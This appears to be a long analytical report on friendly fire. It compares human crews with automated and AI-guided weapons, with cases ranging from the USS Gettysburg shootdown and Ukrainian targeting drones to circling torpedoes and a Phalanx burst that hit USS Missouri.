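The investigators reached a similar conclusion about the whole strike group. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a superior's mistake until he responds. Tiredness may have contributed, since some sailors on the cruiser had been on watch for more than nine hours.

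### Whom the investigators blamed

The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, although they accepted that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited his options. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover. The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group from faulty equipment and inexperienced crews.

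Captain Justin Hodges gave up command of Gettysburg in January 2025. Air Force Times wrote that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times described this as the end of a standard two-year tour and noted that the redacted report does not say whether he was dismissed for cause. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a Navy official said that the penalties for those involved in the deployment's accidents ranged from losing a watch qualification to administrative action under military law, but refused to say who had received which penalty.

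Eyer had predicted that the Navy would make one captain answer for failures that extended far beyond his ship. The investigators criticised people up to and including the fleet commander, which partly rebuts his prediction. But outsiders cannot judge whether the Navy punished as widely as it blamed.

The most important finding for weapon design is that the crew of Gettysburg had enough time to stop the attack. They also had the authority to stop it and evidence that the target was friendly, but they still fired twice. In Iraq, by contrast, the Patriot battalion's tactical director had only seconds after the launch to save Lieutenant White.

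### The comparison between Aegis and Patriot

The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot are natural to compare because they can do nearly the same things. In a study published a month before the shootdown, Kahn and colleagues matched Aegis's settings to Patriot's. Both systems can identify targets automatically or leave that to the crew, and both can pick out threats and wait for a person to engage them. Aegis's Auto-Special mode is equivalent to Patriot's automatic mode.

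Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot. The Navy preferred human decisions, and several qualified sailors would work on identifying a single track even when Aegis could do it alone. One could argue from this contrast that crews who keep control of a weapon will avoid the automation bias of crews who only watch it.

Kahn and colleagues do not go that far. They point out that people confirmed the engagement in some of the Patriot incidents. They also discuss the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending and took it for a military jet. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Human control did not prevent the mistake, because the crew disregarded correct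 information from the machine.

The Gettysburg case weakens the argument further because it involves the error that human control was supposed to prevent. A crew can decide every shot and still depend on a machine for everything it knows about the target. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators found the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They also blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

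Even so, Aegis labelled the jets "unknown", not hostile, and people concluded that they were missiles, so this was not a textbook case of automation bias. The crew erred by treating the absence of a friendly signal as evidence of what the jets were. They also expected missiles and thought their own aircraft had landed, so they might have made the same mistake with much simpler equipment. The public version of the report gives no way to separate the effect of trusting the machine from the effect of that expectation.

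The Navy's scepticism about its equipment also gave little protection against friendly fire when time was short. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual which warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, the crew had to assume that the contact was an enemy. In an attack, a sceptical crew following that advice would therefore do the same thing as a trusting one.

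This does not show that Gettysburg would have done better in an automatic setting, because the outcome would have depended on the criteria for firing. If those criteria had covered an unidentified object on an inbound course, the ship might have attacked all three jets, and a person would have been less likely to stop the third attack. Defenders of the Navy's approach can also fairly say that a tired and poorly integrated crew is a bad test of it. But the Army could make the same excuse for its Patriot crews, and crews are often in that state in wartime.

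### When approval protects a friend

The probability of firing on a friendly aircraft depends on two kinds of human error as well as on the machine:

probability of firing on a friend = m × a + (1 − m) × b

Here m is the probability that the machine labels a friend hostile, a is the probability that a person accepts the wrong label and fires, and b is the probability that a person fires on a friend that the machine has not labelled hostile.

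Suppose the machine labels 10 of every 100,000 friendly aircraft as hostile. If it fired by itself, it would attack all ten. If a crew decides whether to fire, it might accept one wrong label in five and mistake one other friendly aircraft in 100,000 for an enemy. It would then fire on about three friendly aircraft, two because of the machine and one through its own error. If the crew accepted nine wrong labels in ten, it would fire on about ten, so human approval would not reduce the number of friendly aircraft attacked.

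The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong label, the error that *a* measures. Gettysburg's crew made the other kind of error, which *b* measures, and better resistance to automation bias would not have been enough to prevent it. A navy could reduce *b* to zero by letting people reject the machine's targets but never add their own. A captain is unlikely to accept such a rule, because the ship would be defenceless against any missile the machine failed to recognise.

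The two values also change with conditions. Hiding the raw radar data from the crew raises *a*, and expecting an attack raises *b*. Many people on Gettysburg could have objected, but adding another approver helps only if that person has different information or is willing to object.

### Three jets over Kuwait

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 may be another case of human error. If the officials who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 are right, its pilot fired on allied aircraft during an Iranian attack, probably more than once. Their account is much weaker evidence than the Navy's investigation of Gettysburg, because they spoke anonymously and soon after the event.

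If it holds, Kuwait would resemble Gettysburg in that a human error was repeated. Human errors can repeat because a crew that has misunderstood the whole situation will make the same mistake about the next aircraft. This resembles a common worry about automated weapons, that many of them could share the same error. Gettysburg fired on a second jet within two minutes and had started on a third. The sequence ended because one person changed his or her mind out loud, which a machine running the same rule on the same data would not have done.

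### How often people hit their own side

People selected nearly all of the targets in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 Iraq War. In the Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The report argued that the figure soldiers often quoted for earlier wars, about 2 percent, was much too low. For the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, CNA's figure was 17 percent, but it counted all casualties, not only deaths.

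These percentages are uncertain. If each of the 148 deaths had been an independent event, a 95 percent confidence interval for the Gulf War share would run from about 17 to 31 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because one shot can kill several people in the same vehicle. For earlier wars, unreliable records are the bigger problem, since units often could not tell whose shell had killed a soldier and sometimes had reasons not to investigate.

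The friendly-fire share of deaths is also a poor measure of how careful soldiers were, because it depends on how many people the enemy killed. Iraq killed few Americans in 1991. If Iraqi forces had killed ten times as many, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have made up only 3 percent of the total.

Hawley's fratricide rate of 18 percent for Patriot in 2003 is not comparable with CNA's 17 percent for the war as a whole. Hawley divided mistaken engagements by all engagements, while CNA divided friendly-fire casualties by all casualties. The two rates therefore do not show whether Patriot was better or worse than a soldier at recognising friends.

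### Would a machine do better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure because it does not have to protect itself. It also feels no fear or anger, and it need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, the habit of fitting new information into a story one already believes. Arkin linked that habit to the Vincennes disaster. He was mainly concerned with whether robots could obey the laws of war, but his argument also applies to friendly fire. Gettysburg's crew, for example, expected more Houthi missiles and mistook two friendly aircraft for them.

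The argument that a robot need not protect itself applies less well to air defence. A robot scouting a street can be sacrificed, but Aegis protects a ship full of sailors, and its designers cannot ignore the danger to them. Someone has to set the threshold at which it fires, and a commander who fears losing the ship will set it low. Automation would still have an advantage, because the commander would choose the threshold beforehand and others could review it, instead of leaving the decision to a tired captain in the middle of the night.

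An automated system would not have been afraid, but it would have faced the same missing replies as Gettysburg's crew. If its designers had allowed for failures in its own equipment, it could have discounted the missing replies consistently, without relying on one watch to warn the next. Otherwise, it would have made the crew's mistake whenever its equipment failed in this way.

Others argue that human judgement catches what sensors and rules miss, and several cases support this. The shout on Gettysburg saved a third crew from attack. In Iraq, officers at one Patriot battery reportedly examined the flight data before obeying an order to launch, and White's companion lived. In both cases people responded to a sense that something was wrong, and it's hard to write a rule that does this for situations nobody has foreseen.

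But judgement can fail even when people see the target for themselves. The F-15 pilots who shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994 had flown past to identify them by eye, and still mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. The officers who spared White's companion also had more time than the battery that killed White. Human judgement alone therefore does not explain these rescues. An air force that wants more of them should give crews a second source of information and permission to delay firing.

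Larry Lewis of CNA argues that the debate focuses too much on the person who makes the final decision, and that people can exercise control throughout planning and targeting. The Gettysburg incident is good evidence for this. The strike group could have lowered the risk by including the cruiser in the plan for the aircraft's return, or by telling the new watch about the IFF fault. The captain's decision depended on these earlier steps, which other people had failed to take.

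A ship could also require the crew and the machine to agree before firing, as Gettysburg's interlock was meant to do. Suppose that the crew would wrongly fire on one friend in 10,000 and that the machine's veto would fail one time in 100. If the failures were independent, the ship would fire on one friend in a million. If the fault that misled the crew always disabled the veto too, the rate would stay at one in 10,000. To get most of the benefit, engineers would have to give the veto its own source of evidence, such as a separate receiver for IFF replies.

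### What a fair comparison would need

The available figures can't show whether people or machines are safer, mainly because they lack a common denominator. A fair comparison requires the number of friendly aircraft that came within range of each and the number that each attacked. It also requires the number of enemies that each let through, because a crew or machine can avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing.

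Comparisons of crews with machines should count near misses too. Central Command at first announced only the jet that Gettysburg shot down, and the public learned much later about the second missile and the third jet. The crew had misidentified three aircraft, and luck or a shout saved two of them. A comparison that counted only downed aircraft would miss two of these three errors.

A fair comparison of human and machine error rates also requires cases of equal difficulty. People often take over when a machine is unsure, which makes them look worse than they are. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 easy tracks and makes one error, while people handle the 100 hardest and make two. The human error rate is 2 percent and the machine's is 0.01 percent, so people appear 200 times as likely to err. But if the machine would have made ten errors on the hard tracks, its error rate on them would have been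 five times the human rate.

The best way to avoid this problem would be to give trained crews and the automated system the same recorded encounters, including ones with broken IFF and missing data links, and have each decide whether to fire. Another group of crews would decide with the system's advice. Crews in a simulator are not in danger, so they would probably perform better than they would in combat unless the experimenters also tested them tired, under pressure and expecting an attack.

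The Red Sea fighting could supply suitable encounters. More than 30 American surface warships took part in sustained combat there, according to The War Zone, and the Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. Those ships must have tracked very many friendly aircraft without firing on them. To measure how well its crews distinguish friends from enemies, the Navy could start by counting those tracks and the times a crew labelled a friendly aircraft hostile and then corrected itself.

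## Drones that choose targets by camera near friendly troops

Patriot and Aegis can query an aircraft by radio before they fire. Most drones at the front in Ukraine carry no identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, according to Forsal's *Ukraiński operator zestrzelił amerykański dron! Potem to jeszcze opublikował*, and infantrymen have no transponders. A drone that selects its own targets among soldiers and trucks therefore has to rely mainly on its camera to tell friend from enemy.

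### From an image to an attack

Developers first collect pictures, and people draw a box around each object and give it a class, such as "truck", "tank" or "person". The developers then train a neural network until its boxes and labels closely match the human ones. Ukraine has plenty of footage for this. Its deputy defence minister told the BBC that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front line every month (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). Ukraine has trained Delta, its battlefield command system, on an archive of combat video that it is now opening to companies from allied countries, according to DroneXL (2026).

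In flight, a small computer on the drone runs the network on successive camera images. For each object it finds, the network produces a box around it, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software treats the object as a target if the class is on the target list and the score is above a threshold the developers chose. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said the system compares the camera's image with examples loaded beforehand and does not understand the situation as an operator would.

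A confidence score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the drone has labelled an object correctly only if tests on pictures like those it will encounter have shown that about nine in ten labels with that score are right. Smoke, snow or an unusual camera angle can make a high score much less reliable.

Terminal guidance then steers the drone into the target, usually by keeping the object at a fixed point in the camera's view. The drone stores an image of the target and can stay locked on while the target moves, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukrainian companies sell much of this technology as standalone software that fits several kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. An ordinary piloted drone can therefore gain target recognition without looking any different to the troops below.

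### Why "truck" does not mean "enemy truck"

Recognizing an object as a tank does not establish which side it belongs to. An engineer at The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone company, told WhoWhatWhy that its system could distinguish a truck, a decoy and a tank. That would help a drone avoid wasting its warhead on a decoy, but not avoid hitting a friendly tank. The two sides' vehicles can look alike because Russia and Ukraine both entered the war with Soviet-designed vehicles, and each has since captured equipment from the other.

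Suppose that a search area contains 80 enemy trucks and 20 friendly trucks of the same model, along with wrecks and sheds that look a little like trucks. Suppose also that there are enough drones to attack everything the software accepts. These invented results show what happens when the developers raise the threshold:

| Confidence threshold | Enemy trucks attacked | Friendly trucks attacked | Other objects attacked | Friendly share of attacks |
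|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 | 19 | 60 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 56 | 14 | 5 | 19% |

The higher threshold prevents most of the attacks on sheds. It also spares five friendly trucks, but only because the drones attack fewer trucks of every kind. Friendly trucks make up a fifth of the trucks attacked in both rows, and their share of all attacks rises because fewer drones attack sheds.

In the earlier decision rule, the label "truck" has a likelihood ratio of 1, since the network is equally likely to give it to an enemy truck and a friendly one. The decision depends only on how many of each are in the area and how bad each error is. With four enemy trucks for every friendly one, attacking on the label makes sense only if hitting a friendly truck is less than four times as bad as letting an enemy truck go. Few commanders would accept that ratio for a truck full of their own soldiers, so such a drone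 is mainly useful where there are almost no friendly vehicles.

Developers could train the network to recognise allegiance directly. Forces News reports that Ukraine's AI drones are learning from videos of Russian troops, including their uniforms and behaviour. This could raise the likelihood ratio above 1, but mud can hide a painted marking, and a thermal camera may not show the colour of an armband. The network might also learn the wrong cue, such as the presence of a trench, if most of the training videos show Russians in trenches and Ukrainians on roads.

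The Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. A company representative named Vadym told the BBC that the guns have no automatic firing option because AI might fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian, as both may be wearing the same uniform. He said that DevDroid could enable automatic firing but first needed more feedback from ground forces about when it would be safe.

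Recent published research offers little evidence that recognition software can tell friendly forces from enemy ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available models on new military images that included small and partly hidden objects. It used only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", and put cars and buses in the same class as tanks. These classes are reasonable for testing whether models trained on civilian pictures can find military objects, but even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell which side a person or vehicle belongs to. Shuvo, Panth and Chowdhury (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, made greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured versions of an existing set of military drone images, because the originals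 did not cover such conditions. Their study also concerns finding military objects, not identifying which side they belong to.

A third study, *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), did require a judgment about which side an object was on. General-purpose AI models directed a group of drones defending an area against intruders. Three of the models could process images, and each misjudged at least one of three images of harmless civilian drones. One took a quadcopter's propeller guards as a sign that the drone was hostile. These were small models, not targeting software, and three images are far too few to estimate an error rate. None of the three studies tested whether software can tell one army's soldiers from another's.

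### Following a pilot's target or finding one

Most AI-guided attack drones follow a target that a person has picked. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Russia and Ukraine had until then used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had chosen. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units fly one such drone, The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres.

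Used this way, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, and the software does not need to identify whose truck it is following. The pilot has already judged that from the map, the radio and the truck's behaviour. The remaining risk is that something changes after lock-on. At 25 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds. In that time, a friendly vehicle could pass in front of the target and the software could start following it instead. A soldier named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting and found it "raw", particularly against vehicles driving over uneven ground. His comment is undated, and the software may have improved since.

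When a drone finds its own target, no pilot judges whether that target is friendly. The Bumblebee, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and attack with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). The same drone could therefore be fairly safe for a friendly patrol when piloted but dangerous when jamming has cut off its pilot.

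### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that fully autonomous drones had already killed people. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account of a one-time test. He said Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 and switched on what he called "Terminator mode". There was no connection to the drones and no video, and "everything it sees will be killed". Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

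The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, summarising a report by Ars Technica, says the drones flew to the front line before starting the mode, which was meant to detect and attack any target in a set area. UNIAN also notes the risk of friendly fire and attacks on civilians, and says nobody knows how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots.

Almost all of this account comes from Kokhanovskyy, including the number of drones, the lack of any link, the mode and the reported deaths. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town, and reports that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Many outlets have repeated the story, and some commentators now state it as fact, but these reports are not independent evidence because they all trace back to Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones for a living.

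Even if his account is accurate, the later flights are weak evidence of what the drones did. The area was contested, so artillery or piloted drones could have killed the soldiers. Two soldiers and a truck are also at most three targets. The other drones might have crashed, missed, attacked the same targets or hit something that nobody found, and without video there is no way to know. The result doesn't support Kokhanovskyy's claim that "we know everything will be dead".

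No report mentions Ukrainian casualties, but the software, as he described it, would not have stopped the drones from attacking Ukrainian soldiers. If the drones attacked everything they detected, friendly troops were safe only while they were outside the area and the drones stayed within it.

The disclosure also conflicts with Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, military insiders and analysts and concluded that no drone yet combined navigation, detection, target selection and attack without a pilot. Its sources may not have known about a secret test, or may not have counted a single experiment as a weapon.

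### A drone that nobody could recall

The physical evidence is better for a Russian drone that struck near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed three civilians, so this was not fratricide, but the drone's design matters for friendly troops.

Investigators found a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer in the drone but no antenna for communicating with an operator, according to Meduza. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the stored images of terrain that helped it stay on course. They could also see code showing the kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Operators had chosen the petrol station, and the software then selected an object there, probably a propane tank.

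Investigators concluded that some similar drones, which failed to explode and stayed largely intact, had no antennas either. This is stronger evidence than a missing antenna in one wreck, because an explosion could destroy an antenna. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the computers inside. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed the computers' model from the pictures. The analysis of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side.

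The BBC reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's defence forces, examined an earlier Russian drone that sent and received no signals, so nobody could jam it. Without an antenna, the drone also could not receive an order to stop if it threatened friendly troops. Its hardware made it fully autonomous throughout the flight.

The drone also failed to fly around a building and exploded before it reached its target. This was an error of position rather than identification, so even perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented it. A drone flying over friendly trenches could fail in the same way.

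### Limits on where and how long a drone attacks

If a camera cannot reliably recognise friendly troops, planners can instead keep the drone away from them. Before launch, they can draw an area on the map where the drone may attack, or an exclusion zone where it may not. The software calculates a possible target's position and checks it against the boundary.

This protects friendly troops only if the drone knows where it is. When an enemy jams satellite navigation, the drone may have to estimate its position from its last known location, heading and speed. The error then grows with time:

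position error = speed error × time since the last good position

If wind makes the drone's estimated ground speed wrong by 1 metre per second, its estimated position will be off by 600 metres after ten minutes. The boundary of the permitted area effectively shifts by the same distance, perhaps across a friendly trench, while the software still places every target inside the area. False satellite signals could have the same effect.

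An expert told UNN that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could suffer a system error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. At 30 metres per second, that flight takes about 111 minutes, so the same small speed error would put the drone almost 7 kilometres off. A drone can correct the error along the way by matching its camera's view to stored pictures of the ground, as the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently could. This works less well over featureless fields or where snow or shelling has changed the landscape.

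Troops also move. If the navigation error could reach 600 metres and a patrol could walk 1,080 metres towards the area in the 15 minutes before the attack ends, the planner needs a gap of about 1.7 kilometres between the area and the patrol's last known position. With a gap that large, the drone can't help soldiers whose attackers are 200 metres away, and these are the soldiers who most need support. Shrinking the gap makes the drone more useful but also more likely to hit friendly troops.

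A timer can make a drone disarm its warhead, land or destroy itself after a set time. A drone flying at 25 metres per second with a minute left can travel at most 1.5 kilometres, and cutting the time to 30 seconds halves that distance and quarters the area in which it could attack someone. Timers keep working when satellite signals and radio links fail, so they are the most robust of these protections. But they don't protect friendly troops whom the drone finds before time runs out, and a drone that crashes with a live warhead can still kill people below.

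Many drones fly back towards a preset point when they lose contact with their operators. If a drone that selects its own targets does this with its search still switched on, it will look for trucks and people while flying over its own side. Designers can avoid this by making the drone disarm before it turns round, but this safeguard works only if the drone detects the turn.

### Beacons, shared positions and confirmation

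Friendly troops could carry beacons, small transmitters that signal a drone not to attack nearby. As with aircraft IFF, the lack of a signal is only weak evidence that someone is an enemy. The beacon's battery may be flat, or a building may block the signal. Jamming is worse, because it can block the signals from every beacon in a platoon at once. The troops' own jammers could do this while protecting them from enemy drones.

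A beacon that transmits continuously may reveal where the troops are. One that stays silent until it receives a coded query is safer, but the drone has to transmit that query, and the enemy may detect it. A drone without an antenna could use neither kind of beacon, but its camera might recognise an infrared light. Smoke could hide the light, and an enemy with night-vision equipment could see it. Whatever the signal, the drone needs a safety distance. If it is programmed not to attack within 100 metres of a beacon, it will not attack enemies within that distance either.

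Shared position data can protect soldiers who have no beacon. Delta shows Ukrainian commanders a common picture of the battlefield, including a layer for tracking Ukraine's own drones, according to UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони*. Operators also message neighbouring units about when and where their drones will pass. But a drone that loses its link has only the positions it received before the link failed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that once a drone is jammed, only inputs from before launch matter for liability. A similar limit affects the safety of a squad that moved after take-off, because the drone may not have its new position.

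An operator who has to confirm each target may know things the software doesn't, such as that a friendly patrol is due on that road. Confirmation requires a working video link and a picture clear enough to judge. Мартищенко's report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes someone praising software that detects a target a kilometre away and puts a square around it when the operator may not see it at all. That helps find targets, but an operator who approves a square around a few blurred pixels is accepting the software's identification without checking it. Waiting until the drone is closer would help, if the link lasts that long.

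A fibre-optic cable can keep a drone connected to its operator despite jamming. Russia adopted cables on a large scale, and Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that they had proved far more effective than the AI approach. A cable also helps friendly troops, because the operator can watch until impact and turn the drone away. But cables can break, and soldiers on the ground cut them deliberately. UNIAN reports that one soldier told Business Insider that everyone in his unit carried scissors to do this, and that they sometimes cut the cables of Ukrainian drones to be safe.

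### Friendly fire involving drones so far

In the best-documented friendly-fire case involving drones in Ukraine, human operators flying Ukrainian interceptor drones shot down a Ukrainian Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, after mistaking it for a Russian V2U. According to Beskrestnov's reconstruction in Новини Донбасу's *«Вогонь по своїх»*, the Switchblade was on its way to an important target when Ukrainian jamming cut off its control. It flew back to a reserve point and began circling near Ukrainian positions, where the monitoring system wrongly marked it as hostile.

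Forsal puts more blame on the interceptor's operator, who it says fired without verifying the target. Both accounts can be true, because an operator with seconds to act may treat the monitoring system's label as verification. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows that a safeguard against one kind of accident can cause another. When the Switchblade lost contact, it did what its designers intended, which took it to a place where its own side expected enemies.

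Such losses seem to be common, though nobody has published a count. UNIAN reports that the business development director of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said friendly fire and friendly jamming were among the main causes of equipment losses at the front. He thought the losses justified, since it may be better to shoot down anything like a drone that is less than 100 metres away and approaching. A soldier there faces the same decision as an air defence crew, but a mistake usually destroys a drone rather than killing a pilot, so he should need much less evidence before he fires.

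No verified public case from Ukraine or Gaza involves a fully autonomous drone attacking its own side's troops. This is weak evidence that such drones are safe, because the known uses are few and mostly experimental. Some also took place where friendly troops were unlikely to be nearby. For example, Digital Trends reports that Ukraine has tested self-targeting drones against fuel sites and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

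Friendly fire by such a drone could also go unrecognised. Small Wars Journal points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. If one killed soldiers in a friendly patrol at the front, the survivors would have fragments of a quadcopter much like those the enemy flies, and would probably blame the enemy.

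## Weapons that hit their own crew or the units beside them

A commander can keep a patrol out of the area a drone searches, but cannot keep a crew out of reach of its own weapon. A simple product shows why this matters:

probability of hitting a friend per shot = probability of a fault × probability that a friend is within reach × probability that the weapon then hits

Suppose a friendly aircraft comes within reach of a missile in one launch out of 100. The crew who launch it are within reach every time. If the other two terms are equal, the same fault is 100 times as dangerous to the crew as to friendly pilots. Designers add safeguards to lower the last term for the crew, but the weapon starts so close that the crew may have only seconds to stop it or move away. Neighbouring gun crews and ships in the same formation face a similar danger. Frightened allies can also endanger a crew, as when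 an F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar in 2003. In the cases below, the danger came from the weapon itself.

### Torpedoes that circled back

The oldest torpedoes ran straight, so a submarine had to point at its target. Before the First World War, engineers added a gyroscope that let a torpedo turn onto a new course after launch. The crew set the size of the turn, called the gyro angle, while the torpedo was in its tube (Amusing Planet, 2019). If the steering fails and the torpedo keeps turning, it travels in a circle and may return to the submarine. Submariners call this a circular run.

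The best-documented case is the loss of the American submarine USS Tang in the Formosa Strait in October 1944. The U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a damage report based on survivors' accounts, describes a night attack on a Japanese convoy. Tang was on the surface with two torpedoes left, which the crew had spent about an hour checking. They had found that the steering moved freely. One torpedo ran straight. The captain had pointed the submarine so that the other needed no turn, but it curved sharply to the left as soon as it left the tube. The crew went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but this only moved the point of impact further aft. The torpedo hit Tang near the stern about 20 seconds after it was fired. The sinking killed 78 men and left nine survivors, according to Cold War Boats.

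As a safeguard, a small propeller turned as the torpedo moved through the water and armed the warhead only after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. At its rated speed of 29 knots, the torpedo would have covered about 325 yards in 20 seconds, so it had probably been armed for eight seconds when it struck. An arming distance of 400 yards might have saved the submarine, and it would not have affected Tang's other shots that night, which the crew fired from 600 yards or more. But a torpedo turning in a wider circle would still have been armed when it came back, and the crew would have been unable to torpedo an escort within 400 yards.

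A circular run probably also sank USS Tullibee in March 1944. The Navy's damage report mentions evidence for this. *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017), an official naval history, states it as fact but adds that the type of torpedo is unknown. The torpedo that sank Tang was a new electric model, the Mark 18. The older Mark 14 also tended to run in circles, and the Navy never completely solved the problem, although no American submarine is known to have been sunk by a circling Mark 14.

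By 1944, American submariners had good reason to distrust their torpedoes. The Mark 14 had run too deep, exploded early and failed to explode on impact. According to Cox, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance at first blamed the captains for missing. Crews still relied on the torpedoes because they had no better way to attack a convoy.

### How a torpedo can stop itself

The Navy's damage report mentions that the Bureau of Ordnance was developing an "anti-circular-run device". The Mark 35, a homing torpedo the Navy developed after the war, included such a feature, according to NavWeaps.

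In principle, a device to prevent circular runs uses the torpedo's gyroscope to compare its heading with its initial heading. If the torpedo turns too far, a switch shuts down the motor or makes the warhead safe. Carlson describes a version that triggers after a 180-degree turn. It would probably have worked on Tang's torpedo, which her crew watched turn through 180 degrees before it hit. But if a faulty gyroscope causes the circle, a switch that depends on the same gyroscope may fail too. The Navy's damage report does not identify which part of Tang's torpedo failed.

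If a torpedo starts running inside the submarine, the crew can also trip the switch by turning the submarine, which turns the torpedo with it. In a first-hand account from the Naval Submarine League, a torpedo's battery had started up on board, inches from the warhead, and its motor was speeding up. The crew changed course to trip the switch, but the gyroscope was still locked, as it normally is before launch, so the switch could not move. The crew eventually managed to shut the torpedo down.

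USS Scorpion, an American submarine lost in 1968, should not count as a known case of a submarine endangered by its own torpedo. Some writers have argued that she was making this same turn when she sank. But IUSSCAA, a veterans' association for the Navy's undersea surveillance system, published an analysis of sound recordings indicating that the supposed change of course took place after her hull had collapsed, while the wreckage was sinking almost vertically.

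Homing torpedoes can return to the submarine that fired them even when nothing is broken. An acoustic torpedo steers towards propeller noise from any vessel, and the submarine that fired it is often the nearest source. The German navy's acoustic torpedo, which the Allies called the GNAT, therefore ran straight for 400 metres before its homing system switched on, according to WW2DB. Crews also had standing orders to dive to 60 metres and stop the engines after firing, which suggests that the navy did not fully trust the straight run to protect the submarine. Some historians have suspected that a torpedo of this kind sank U-972, but nobody has found the wreck, and Allied warships may have sunk her.

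Later American homing torpedoes used a straight run too. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Five*, a history of post-war torpedoes, describes one that ran straight to the target area and then searched in circles. Designers could hardly make a circling torpedo shut down whenever it turned halfway round, so they had to limit its movements another way. According to Time, programming kept the Mark 46 torpedo from returning to shallow depths, where it might hit the ship that had launched it. In one test, a Mark 46 kept ramming an American submarine until the submarine escaped by surfacing. The drawback of this safeguard is that an enemy submarine could escape the same way.

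### A ship's gun that doesn't ask who is there

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that American warships have carried since 1980 as their last defence against missiles. It has its own radars and computer, and can either fire by itself or recommend firing to an operator. It checks whether an object is approaching, whether the object could still turn to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within set limits. It does not use IFF, so friendly objects can also pass these tests.

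On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired two anti-ship missiles towards a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that gives a strong radar echo and can draw a missile away. The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, had set the ship's Phalanx to acquire targets automatically. It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit Missouri. Nobody was hurt.

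Missouri was two to three nautical miles (3.7 to 5.6 kilometres) away. The Phalanx has an effective range of only about 1.5 kilometres, but its rounds can fly about 5.5 kilometres, so rounds fired at something else can endanger a ship that is too far away for the gun to hit reliably. An operator would have had little chance to limit the burst. The Phalanx of that period fired 50 rounds a second, so it would have fired 100 rounds if the operator had taken two seconds to notice the mistake.

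Jarrett's gun misidentified the chaff, and Missouri was in the line of fire. IFF would not have helped much, because chaff carries no transponder. A rule against firing toward Missouri would have protected her, but it would also have left a gap in Jarrett's defences against Iraqi missiles.

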